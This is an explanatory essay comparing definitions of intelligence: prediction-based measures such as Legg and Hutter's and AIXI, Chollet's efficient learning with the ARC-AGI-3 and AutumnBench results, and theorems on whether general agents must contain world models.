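Legg and Hutter use the same weights for environments. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

summed over all computable environments μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. The agent is π, and V is the total reward it can expect in μ. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a high V for chess and a low one almost everywhere else, so a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off beats it. The choice of universal computer affects the weights, and Legg and Hutter admit that it can change the ranking of agents.

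Their measure counts prediction only insofar as it helps an agent get rewards. On a playground slide, for example, suppose that in round k resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives none, and sliding down gives 2^(−k). Over two rounds, climbing and then sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting twice. An agent that maximises only its next reward never climbs. A second agent keeps the same kind of record but maximises its estimated total reward over the next two rounds, so it climbs and gets more reward.

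### AIXI's search

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Υ, joins Solomonoff's predictor to a planner. If x stands for an observation with its reward r, and the agent plans from round k to round m, it picks the action aₖ that maximises

Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ).

The last factor, ξ, is the predictor. It gives a weight to every program that would produce those observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. The alternating sums and maxima are a search, in which the agent averages over the possible outcomes of each action, assuming that it will choose the best action in every later round. With 4 actions, 10 possible observations and 5 rounds, the search has 40⁵, or about 100 million, branches.

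Legg and Hutter pair Solomonoff's predictor with passive environments and AIXI with active ones, where they say success takes more than being an "insightful spectator". This is strong evidence that intelligence is not the same thing as accurate prediction, because even a perfect predictor needs something else to turn its predictions into choices.

An agent could try to predict its own choices too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a single mixture with one part for the agent's policy and another for its environment. But an agent would still need some way to compare its options, because accurately predicting that it will take the worse of two jobs gives it no reason to take that job.

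### Charging for computing time

Neither M nor Υ depends on how long an agent thinks. In Υ the agent and the environment take turns, so the glass falling off the shelf would stay in midair until the agent had finished thinking. An agent that thinks for a thousand years before each move therefore scores the same as one that makes the same moves immediately.

Legg and Hutter defend leaving resource limits out of the definition of intelligence, calling them "superfluous, or wrong". They are superfluous if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, and wrong if some new kind of computer could escape them. Legg and Hutter add that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. The rat is a good example, but the claim that limits are superfluous doesn't fit their formula. Real limits hurt a slow agent because the world changes while it thinks,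 whereas in their formula the world doesn't change until the agent acts. An agent does still score higher in their formula if it learns from little data.

Legg (2011) acknowledges in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the lack of a time limit also makes the measure hard to use. Researchers have proposed several fixes.

Leonid Levin's complexity, from 1973, adds running time to length:

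Kt(x) = min over p of [l(p) + log₂ t(p)],

where t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes to produce x. A 60-bit program that runs for 2⁵⁰ steps scores 110, so it loses to a 90-bit program that needs only 2¹⁰ steps and scores 100. A computer can calculate Kt, at least in principle, because it can stop any program that has run too long to win. The price is that a simple pattern counts as complex if it takes a long time to compute. To keep the choice of computer from mattering much, one also has to assume that the machines can imitate each other without much slowdown.

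José Hernández-Orallo used Kt to build the C-Test, a set of letter puzzles that people have taken. The puzzle "a, d, g, j, _" has a complexity of 9, and "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, _" has a complexity of 14. (The answers are m and d.) Legg and Hutter object that the C-Test tests only passive prediction.

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *speed prior*, which gives less weight to programs that take longer. It runs all programs in phases, and in phase i a program of length l gets 2^(i−l) steps. The weight of a sequence x is

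S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) Σₚ 2^(−l(p)),

where the inner sum covers the programs that produce x within phase i. Roughly, doubling the running time halves the weight. The predictor therefore assumes that the world is cheap to compute, and gives up Solomonoff's guarantee for worlds that aren't. It isn't quick either. Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2016 that no algorithm can compute it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the sequence's length.

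Both repairs penalise *hypotheses about the world* that take longer to run. They favour worlds that are easy to simulate, but don't reward an agent for simulating them quickly. Hutter's time-bounded AIXI limits the agent itself, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per move. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, counting only programs it can prove never overestimate their reward. It is guaranteed to do at least as well as any program that meets these conditions, but the guarantee doesn't cover other programs. It still needs about t × 2^l steps for each move. With programs of 100 bits and a millisecond for each, one move would take about 10²⁷ seconds, or three billion times the age of the universe.

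*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) sketches a more practical approach that adapts the measure to finite time and draws games at random from a language for describing games. The scores would depend on which games the language makes easy to describe, so this version is somewhat less universal.

### Trained to predict

It matters where in a system prediction takes place. In a language model, for example, prediction is the objective for the first and largest part of training. The model reads text and gives a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. If it gave the actual next token a probability of 1/4, the penalty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty.

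The same penalties measure how well the model could compress the text. Matt Mahoney, who later raised doubts about prediction, proposed text compression as a test of machine intelligence in 1999. In 2007 Legg and Hutter reported about 1.5 bits per character of English for the best programs and about 1 for people. Large language models have since got below 1, not counting the size of the model itself. Legg and Hutter doubted that a good compressor would easily become a general AI. Language models have weakened that doubt because they got much of their breadth from training on prediction, though developers also train them in other ways.

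When a language model is in use, there is no recorded next token to compare with its output. A program picks each token from the model's probabilities, and the resulting text affects whoever reads it. The model therefore works as a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. If developers have further trained it with rewards, its probabilities reflect what earned reward rather than estimate what a person would write next.

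A model trained on prediction doesn't necessarily predict the consequences of what it writes. It may have learned to, because working out a sum helps to predict the last line of a worked example, and some models reason at length before they answer. It may also have learned something closer to a reflex. Conversely, an old-fashioned chess engine steps through future positions using rules a programmer wrote, with no training on prediction.

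Accurately predicting the wrong thing can even make an agent worse. Maia, a chess program that Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues presented in 2020, learned to predict the moves of amateurs. It predicts them better than much stronger engines do, but it plays roughly like an amateur because the moves it learned to predict include mistakes. A defender of prediction can answer that a good player predicts which moves win, but then the player's goal determines which predictions matter, and purely predictive definitions of intelligence are meant to leave out goals.

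### Bodies, superintelligence and evolution

Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, who favour the predictive view, concede that adaptive behaviour takes more than prediction. An organism also has to use its body to fit an abstract prediction to its situation. For example, someone who has read about sailing knows that a boat slows as it turns into the wind, but she has to feel how a particular boat responds to a particular gust. They argue that language models are good at abstract prediction but weak at fitting it to a situation in this way. Someone who equates intelligence with accurate prediction could reply that fitting a prediction to a particular boat simply makes it more accurate. That answers only part of the point, because Poth and colleagues also tie adaptive behaviour to saving energy and staying alive, which are goals rather than predictions.

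In an IEET essay, AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds, meaning those far beyond the human level, might not experience time as a linear flow, in which case predicting the future might matter little to them. He calls these thoughts speculative, and they are hard to test. However it experiences time, anything that acts to bring about a result still has to choose its action before the result arrives. Prediction in the broad sense also includes estimates of unobserved things as well as future ones, so it doesn't depend on a sense of flowing time.

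Humanity is the weakest of Mahoney's three counterexamples in the same essay, because it consists of people who make predictions, including through weather services and insurance companies. The internet is a place where agents act, and it is hard to name a goal that the internet itself pursues. Evolution is a stronger counterexample because it produced eyes and wings through variation and selection, with no model of what would happen next.

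One reply is that a simple model of natural selection has the same mathematical form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. In the model, each type's new share of the population is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. Bayes' rule has probabilities in place of shares and the likelihood of the evidence in place of fitness. So a population can behave as if it were weighing hypotheses about its environment. But it tests each hypothesis on living animals instead of testing it first in a model. Someone who holds that intelligence is prediction can refuse to call evolution intelligent, but the obvious reason to refuse is that evolution has no goals, which is a separate matter from prediction.

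## Is intelligence the ability to learn new tasks efficiently?

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the eyes and wings of modern birds, while a crow may learn to open an unfamiliar bin in an afternoon. On one view, intelligence is this ability to gain a lot of skill from a little experience, and how well an agent predicts or acts at any one moment matters less.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the best-known definition of intelligence as efficient learning. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. He presents this definition as useful for building and testing machines, not as the only correct one.

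### Skill that a developer can buy

A person who plays chess well had to learn it, and the same ability would have let her learn many other things, so her skill is decent evidence of intelligence. Chollet argues that a program's skill isn't, because its developers can write good openings into it or have it play millions of practice games. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, they can give it as much skill as they like. He concludes that skill at a task never shows intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a wide range of new tasks. In his view, people who call the chess program intelligent are confusing the programmers' thinking with the program it produced.

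Skill still matters. A hospital that wants a program to read X-rays has no reason to care how many X-rays it trained on, and Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when people only want the specified task done. Developers might also train a system in enough skills to cover most of what people do, and the AI researcher Richard Sutton has argued that general methods that exploit more computing power work best in the long run. But trained skills are not enough when an agent meets something its developers didn't foresee, and generality includes handling environments the agent has never met.

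### The parts of the definition

Chollet separates a learner from what it produces. Suppose a cook experiments in an unfamiliar kitchen and then writes down a bread recipe. The recipe is what Chollet calls a *skill program*, a fixed procedure for one task. Following it may produce excellent bread, but the recipe can't learn anything, so the intelligence belongs to the cook.

The *scope* is the set of tasks used to compare learners, with a value for each task. Chollet chooses tasks that people can learn and rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale. He points out that people are specialists too. They are excellent at finding their way in two dimensions, worse in three and hopeless in four.

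The other parts use Kolmogorov complexity, which Chollet writes as H(x). H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Sol is the shortest skill program that performs well enough in new situations.

*Priors* are the share of Sol that the learner already contains before it starts:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | learner)] / H(Sol).

*Experience* is the relevant new information in each step of practice, added up over all steps t:

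E = Σₜ [H(Sol | learnerₜ) − H(Sol | learnerₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol).

This counts what the data offer, whether or not the learner takes it in.

*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of Sol still missing when one has both the learner's starting state and Train, the shortest program that handles the practice situations perfectly:

GD = H(Sol | Train, learner) / H(Sol).

Chollet uses points on a line to show that the simplest account of past experience can be poor preparation for new situations. During training, the learner finds that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", so one of the shortest rules that fit is "true above zero". That rule gets the test point, −0.1, wrong, because the correct label is "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

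Each task then contributes

value × skill × GD / (P + E),

and the system's intelligence is the average over the scope. The full formula also averages over the different courses that practice might take, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time scores less.

No computer can calculate H exactly, so Chollet also gives a practical rule, which is to compare how much experience learners need to reach a fixed level of skill. The learners should start with similar knowledge, and the tasks should be ones they can all master.

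### Ten trials or ten thousand

Suppose two agents play a fairground game in which a ball takes five seconds to roll down through pins into one of several slots. They win by naming the slot before the ball lands. Both reach 95% accuracy, but one needs 10 balls to do so and the other needs 10,000.

To apply Chollet's formula, suppose that Sol is 1,000 bits long, that both agents start with half of it (P = 0.5), and that GD is 0.4 for both. Each ball offers up to 50 bits of new information. The quick learner absorbs all of it, so 10 balls supply the missing 500 bits. Its E is 0.5, and GD / (P + E) is 0.4. The slow learner absorbs only a twentieth of a bit from each ball, so the next ball offers much the same information, which adds to E again. Its E comes to about 475 and its GD / (P + E) to about 0.0008, which makes it nearly 500 times less intelligent at this task.

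But the ratio depends on how much information the balls offer and how much the learner already knows, not on the number of balls itself. If the slow learner had watched through a dirty window, so that each ball offered it only a twentieth of a bit, its E would also be 0.5 and the two would tie. If the quick learner's developer had built in 99% of Sol, its GD could be at most 0.01, so its ratio would fall from 0.4 to about 0.01.

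Other views rank the two agents differently. If intelligence is accurate prediction, they are equal once both have finished learning. Gamez's crystallized score would then be the same for both, while the quick learner's fluid score would be higher during its ten balls and then drop to zero. Legg and Hutter count rewards from the start, so they would normally favour the quick learner, which wins prizes while the other is still practising. If intelligence is *fast* prediction, the ranking depends on how long each agent takes to name a slot. If the quick learner's model has a real-time factor of 0.5, it needs ten seconds to simulate a five-second roll, so it always answers too late to win a prize.

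### Learning against the clock

Chollet's formula also doesn't limit how long a learner may think between balls. If the quick learner thinks for a day after each one, it needs ten days. The slow learner can watch 10,000 balls in about 14 hours, so if the fair closes tomorrow, only the slow learner will be any good by then.

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. In his view, an intelligent system has limited processing power, works in real time, must accept tasks nobody prepared it for, and learns from its own experience. A paramedic at a crash meets all these conditions. She doesn't know the patient's history, can't run every test, and has to act within a minute, even though a better answer might occur to her in an hour.

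By Wang's standard, Hutter's AIXI isn't intelligent, because it assumes unlimited computing power and so never has to decide what to leave out. Speed matters in Wang's definition, but simulation isn't the only way to be fast. The paramedic may save more time by ignoring an irrelevant detail than by picturing its consequences more quickly. Wang also gives no formula for weighing data against time, so we can't use his definition to compare an agent that needs less data with one that needs less time.

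Chen objects to definitions based on adaptation because tardigrades can survive freezing and some viruses infect several species, yet few people would call either intelligent. This objection works against definitions that count any successful adaptation, but not against Wang's, because a tardigrade inherits its hardiness instead of learning it.

Chollet lists computing, time, energy and risk as other resources that a measure of intelligence could include, but leaves them out because he thinks efficient use of information is the most useful target for AI research. He and Wang therefore agree that intelligence means achieving a lot with limited resources, but disagree about which resources matter.

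### Is learning just updating a predictor?

Chen thinks his definition of intelligence, accurate prediction plus the ability to benefit from it, already covers learning efficiency. For example, a student preparing for an exam predicts few answers correctly at first, but her predictions improve as she learns from feedback which lines of reasoning work. On this account, learning efficiently means having a predictor that quickly becomes accurate. Chen adds that with unlimited data and computing, every system that can update will eventually become accurate, so these systems differ only in how fast they update.

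He says Chollet assumes unlimited data, but that seems inconsistent with Chollet's formula, which divides by experience. The reduction doesn't depend on this, though, and it looks right for the fairground game, where the only thing to learn is where the ball will go.

But it doesn't make learning efficiency the same as predictive accuracy. The two fairground players are equally accurate and differ only in how fast they became so. If speed of updating distinguishes learners, Chen has described Chollet's quantity in terms of prediction without showing that the quantity is unnecessary.

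Some learning also improves choices without improving predictions of what happens. Someone new to a Rubik's cube can see what each twist does and, with patience, could predict the result of any sequence. She still can't solve it, because she has to learn which sequences to try. Chen describes problem solving as predicting the best move and could say the same here, but counting every good choice as a prediction would again make the claim untestable. A learner also has to decide what to observe. Two students with identical predictors will improve at different rates if one keeps rereading a chapter she already knows.

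Chen also objects that the definition would make AI systems far more intelligent than people, because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of items quickly. But Chollet gives no credit for tasks that need only memory, because their generalisation difficulty is zero. Chen's objection about learning curves is stronger. Suppose one student reaches 90% after 10 lessons and 95% after 1,000, while another takes 50 lessons to reach 90% but only 100 to reach 95%. Under the definition, the first student is more intelligent if the threshold is 90%, and the second is more intelligent if it is 95%. Chollet requires testers to fix the threshold in advance, but the result still depends on which one they choose. Finally, Chen cites studies in which children learn better than adults, which would mean that intelligence declines with age. Chollet could accept that for some tasks, but most people don't use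 the word "intelligence" that way.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue written in reply to Chollet, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced the test now called ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that developers may have undermined this safeguard, perhaps unintentionally, by training models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. For example, Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to colours in its reasoning the same way the test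 does, though nobody had given it the mapping. If models were trained this way, their skill again comes from extensive training rather than efficient learning.

The foundation's new test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small video games, 110 of them private. Each is played on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so she has to work out both by playing. Each game has several levels, and in later ones she has to combine what she learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed.

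If a good human player needed h actions to finish a level and the AI needed a, the AI scores (h/a)², up to a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so an agent that finishes only the first three of five levels can't score above 40% for the game.

*ARC-AGI-3* doesn't count elapsed time, reasoning steps or tool use when scoring a player. Its designers made the games turn-based to test reasoning instead of reflexes, so nothing changes until the player acts, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a nine-hour limit for entries in the public competition, but finishing well within the limit doesn't improve a program's score.

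*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. That is reasonable for an agent new to a game, since every action gives it experience. But the action count also includes moves that carry out a plan once the agent understands the game, so an agent that learns well but plans inefficient routes also loses points.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (as rescored in April). In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that shows the game to the model and sends back the model's moves) and 99.9% with another.

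The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It saves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses what OpenAI calls *compaction* to summarise long histories.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why this might matter. According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI saved the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced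 a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and the public games are easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra points the same way.

A model of this kind doesn't normally retrain while it plays. What it learns about a game exists only in the record it can read on its next turn, so a harness that deletes the record also deletes what the model learned, and can make it look like a slow learner. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore comes mostly from how much of its work Astra keeps, rather than from how well it can work out rules.

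Results at different reasoning-effort settings support this. Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across these settings on the Standard harness, but stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, even with reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so compaction or some other part of the adapter probably matters as well.

Adding memory is more ordinary than adding a strategy for the games, because OpenAI uses saved reasoning and compaction in its regular products. The foundation had earlier asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness seems to have added skill at particular games.

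Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency even after machines could finish the games, but by the test's measure they haven't. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra generally intelligent, because the games are small and have fixed rules and a definite way to win.

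The way Astra played is also evidence about how learning relates to prediction. Its notes listed objects, positions, rules and the order of planned moves. In a separate trial where it could write programs, it built a maze solver and a model of some moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. Efficient learning in these games seems to involve building a world model and searching with it, though the trial doesn't show that a learner has to work that way.

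*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports a later score of 16.53 in the public competition, where programs run without network access on games their developers have never seen. This score doesn't show a decline from Astra's, because the games and conditions are different.

### Asking about the model itself

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly what an agent has learned. In its WorldTest method, the agent first explores an environment with no goal or reward, for as long as it likes, and can restart it at will. The agent then has to solve a problem in the same environment or an altered version. It knows the type of problem in advance, but not the details. The idea is that someone who knows a kitchen well can guess how the food in a covered pot is doing, notice that someone has moved the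 knives, and plan a meal.

AutumnBench applies the method to 43 small grid worlds, with three problems for each. In the first, the agent watches a partly hidden sequence and picks the missing piece from six options. In the second, it has to spot when a rule changes. In the third, it has to make part of the grid match a given arrangement.

People scored 90.2%, while OpenAI's o3, the best of the five models in the main test, scored 27.5%. But the human score is based on the 80th percentile for each problem, not the average. About 20 of the 517 participants tried each problem, so a problem that only five of them solved could count as solved. The researchers chose the 80th percentile because online volunteers often don't try very hard. Each model had a single attempt.

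In a 2026 revision, Warrier and colleagues added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9%. It did best at planning, with 55.8%, but an agent that pressed keys at random reached about 40% of the planning goals within 1,000 steps. Opus 4.6 is also the model that scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, so its AutumnBench result is weak evidence about the models released later that year.

People and models explored differently. Restarting and waiting each made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, but together made up less than 7% of every model's in the main test. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After restarting, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as an experimenter does when changing one thing at a time. The researchers suspect this helps people learn, but they haven't tested it by making people explore less or models restart more. Models also tended to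 keep a rule after seeing evidence against it.

In the most telling test of the predictive view, Warrier and colleagues gave a program the exact code of each world, so it had nothing to learn and could simulate what would happen without any errors in the rules. It still did significantly worse than people on all three types of problem. A better way of using the same simulator might have closed the gap, since chance plays a part in 17 of the worlds and the program searched no more than ten moves deep when planning. This still counts against reducing learning to prediction, because the program already had a perfect predictive model and lacked a better way to use it.

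### What the scores mix together

Neither test measures Chollet's P, which is how much an agent knew beforehand. A large model has trained on more text and games than anyone could get through in a lifetime, and a human volunteer has decades of experience with solid objects. New games make this knowledge less useful, but an agent that finishes a level in ten moves may be an excellent learner or may have practised on something similar.

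The tests don't separate fast thinking from slow thinking either. In AutumnBench, people explored worlds that ran at three to eight frames per second, while the models had no time limit. On ARC-AGI-3, a model that simulates a plan in a millisecond scores the same as one that takes an hour, if they make the same moves. Costs give some idea of the resources that the action count leaves out. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. Wang would want the score to reflect some of that difference.

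A low score could also come from poor exploration, a wrong model, a weak search or a bad memory. AutumnBench's three types of problem help a little in telling these causes apart, but each agent gathers its own evidence, so one that explores badly may fail however well it reasons. Testers could separate the causes better by showing every agent the same recording of an unfamiliar game before asking questions about it. They could then test whether speed matters by letting the game keep running while the agent thinks.

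## Must a general agent contain a model of its world?

An agent that masters an unfamiliar game may build a world model, but that doesn't show it had to. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot can look to find the table, so it doesn't need an internal description of the room that goes out of date whenever someone moves a chair. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory at MIT, collected empty drinks cans from people's offices by reacting to its current sensor readings. Brooks thought all intelligent behaviour could come from similar loops of perceiving and acting.

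Later agents seemed to support Brooks. DeepMind's Gato (2022), for example, used one network to play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, without a separate world model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues count Gato among the systems that have largely supported Brooks, but they prove that any sufficiently general agent must have a world model encoded in its policy. A gap in Brooks's argument suggests why. A robot can find out where a table is by looking at it, but it can't see what will happen if it leans on the table.

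### The good regulator theorem

An older result seems to show that Brooks was wrong. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator, such as a thermostat, keeps something else steady. Writers still take the title literally. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for instance, accepts that regulation requires an internal model and gives the thermostat as an example.

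In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state S, the regulator makes a response R, and the two together produce an outcome Z. A good regulator makes the outcome vary as little as possible. They measure variation by the entropy H(Z), which is 0 bits if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

Suppose a gardener wants the soil in a flower bed to be equally damp every evening. She gives it two cans of water on dry days and none on wet days. On showery days, one large can or two small ones would work equally well. If she tosses a coin to choose between them, the soil is just as damp, but the weather no longer determines her response. Conant and Ashby exclude this kind of needless complexity, so the regulator's response depends only on the state of the system. They call this mapping, here from weather to watering, a model.

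Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator. For example, it doesn't apply to the gardener with the coin. Richens and Everitt (2024) object in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the mapping can also be trivial. If the flower bed is indoors, the best policy is one can a day whatever the weather, and this constant response would count as a "model" of the weather. Low entropy also doesn't mean success, since a gardener who lets the soil dry out completely gets the same result every evening.

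Control theorists have a stricter result, the *internal model principle*, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) presents alongside Conant and Ashby's. A controller that perfectly cancels every disturbance in a class must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, to cancel any steady hum at 100 cycles per second, whatever its loudness, a controller must contain something that oscillates at that rate. This copy is more like a real model than the gardener's mapping is, but it runs at the same speed as the hum, a real-time factor of 1.

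Virgo and colleagues repair the good regulator theorem by changing what "model" means. They list every pair of an agent state and an environment state, and mark the good pairs. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good pairs that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and receives new information.

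Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its one "belief", that the door is in an acceptable position, never changes. They accept that this model is trivial, and that such models belong as much to the observer as to the agent. Accepting such models lets them explain simple robots like Herbert, but it also means that having a model in their sense doesn't distinguish a general agent from a doorstop.

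### Reading a model off a policy

Richens and colleagues get a stronger result by requiring competence at many goals instead of one. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. A world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

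The simplest goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Composite goals put these simple goals, or sub-goals, in sequence or join alternatives with "or". The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, a robot's goal of cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, and then returning to its charger has a depth of 3. The depth is still 3 if the robot can clean the rooms in either order.

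The agent is a policy that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far, and outputs an action. It has a *failure rate* δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible robot achieves a goal 60% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.5 achieves it at least 30% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy alone is enough to calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

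|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a sticky door opens on half of all pushes, so P = 0.5, and a robot can handle goals of depth 101. If δ is 0, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. If δ is 0.5, the bound rises to 0.10. With δ = 0.9, the bound is still about 0.07 if the robot can handle goals of depth 1,001. So even an agent that often fails at very long goals must contain an accurate model.

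The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the door opens on only 1% of pushes, the error bound at depth 101 is 0.014 even for a perfect agent. That is larger than the probability itself, so the estimate may be zero. Agents with limited depth therefore need to model only common events.

The proof relies on giving the robot either-or goals and observing only its first move. For the sticky door, the goal could be either to push straight away and then open the door on at most k of 50 attempts, or to beep straight away and then open it on more than k of 50. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, getting back to the door to push it and getting the right result, so 50 attempts plus the first move give the goal a depth of 101.

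The robot can't influence whether the door opens, so its best choice is the likelier option. If k is 45, it should push, and if k is 2, it should normally beep. As k rises from 0 to 50, a perfect robot switches from beeping to pushing at the median number of openings, which is within one of 50P. If it switches at 15, an investigator can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time without seeing the robot touch the door.

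An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. With δ = 0.5, it can choose the worse option only if that option is at least half as likely as the better one. For a door with P = 0.5, it must therefore switch at a k between 23 and 27, which gives an estimate between 0.46 and 0.54. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities to recover. An investigator could find each one in about six questions by halving the range of k each time, or about 12,000 questions in all.

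One objection is that these goals are bets on P, so an agent that is good at them must know P almost by definition. Everyday tasks, such as making dinner, don't require a robot to open a door at most 15 times out of 50. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof uses only a small subset of the possible goals, and they expect many other sets of simple tasks would also work. That seems plausible, but they haven't shown that everyday tasks form such a set.

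The theorem does need a range of goals. A policy for a single goal that picks one of 5 actions in each of 20 states carries at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46, bits of information, which is far too little to specify 2,000 probabilities. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent isn't competent across the whole set of goals, more than one world model fits its behaviour equally well. Real agents tend to be near-perfect only at bottlenecks, such as a doorway that every route passes through, so an investigator may recover an accurate model of the doorway and little else.

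### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. They recovered a model from each agent's answers and compared it with the generated world. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from about 0.16 for the least trained agents to 0.03 for the most trained.

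The error also fell roughly as one over the square root of n, where n is the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average shortfall from the best possible success rate was 4%. The method worked well on average even though the agents broke the theorem's assumptions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the guarantee worthless. Testing the same agents on deeper goals helped little beyond a certain depth. For the most trained agents, the error was 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600, presumably because their own knowledge had become the limit.

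However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each one learned transition probabilities from its training steps and used them to choose its actions. The recovery method had no access to those probabilities, so the experiment shows that an investigator can recover a model that is known to be there. Recovering an accurate model from agents trained without one would be better evidence against Brooks.

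### Goals that need no model

According to a second theorem by Richens and colleagues, *myopic* agents can do without a model. These agents pursue only goals that the next step will achieve or miss. An optimal myopic agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. A commuter who always takes the left-hand ticket barrier because it sticks less often may not know whether the barriers work 90% and 80% of the time, or 20% and 10%. Her choice shows that the left barrier works at least as often as the right one, but it doesn't narrow down how often either one works.

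This result shows that an agent can be perfect at a whole class of goals and still contain no recoverable model, so the main theorem isn't true by definition. Catching a falling glass by reflex is close to this case, because the movement succeeds or fails almost at once.

An agent can also achieve some non-myopic goals without a model. In these environments, an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach any given state, which is enough if the goal has no deadline. An agent needs a model for goals where one result rules out another, because it has to judge its chances beforehand.

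### Random choices and hidden states

The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can always see what state it is in. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

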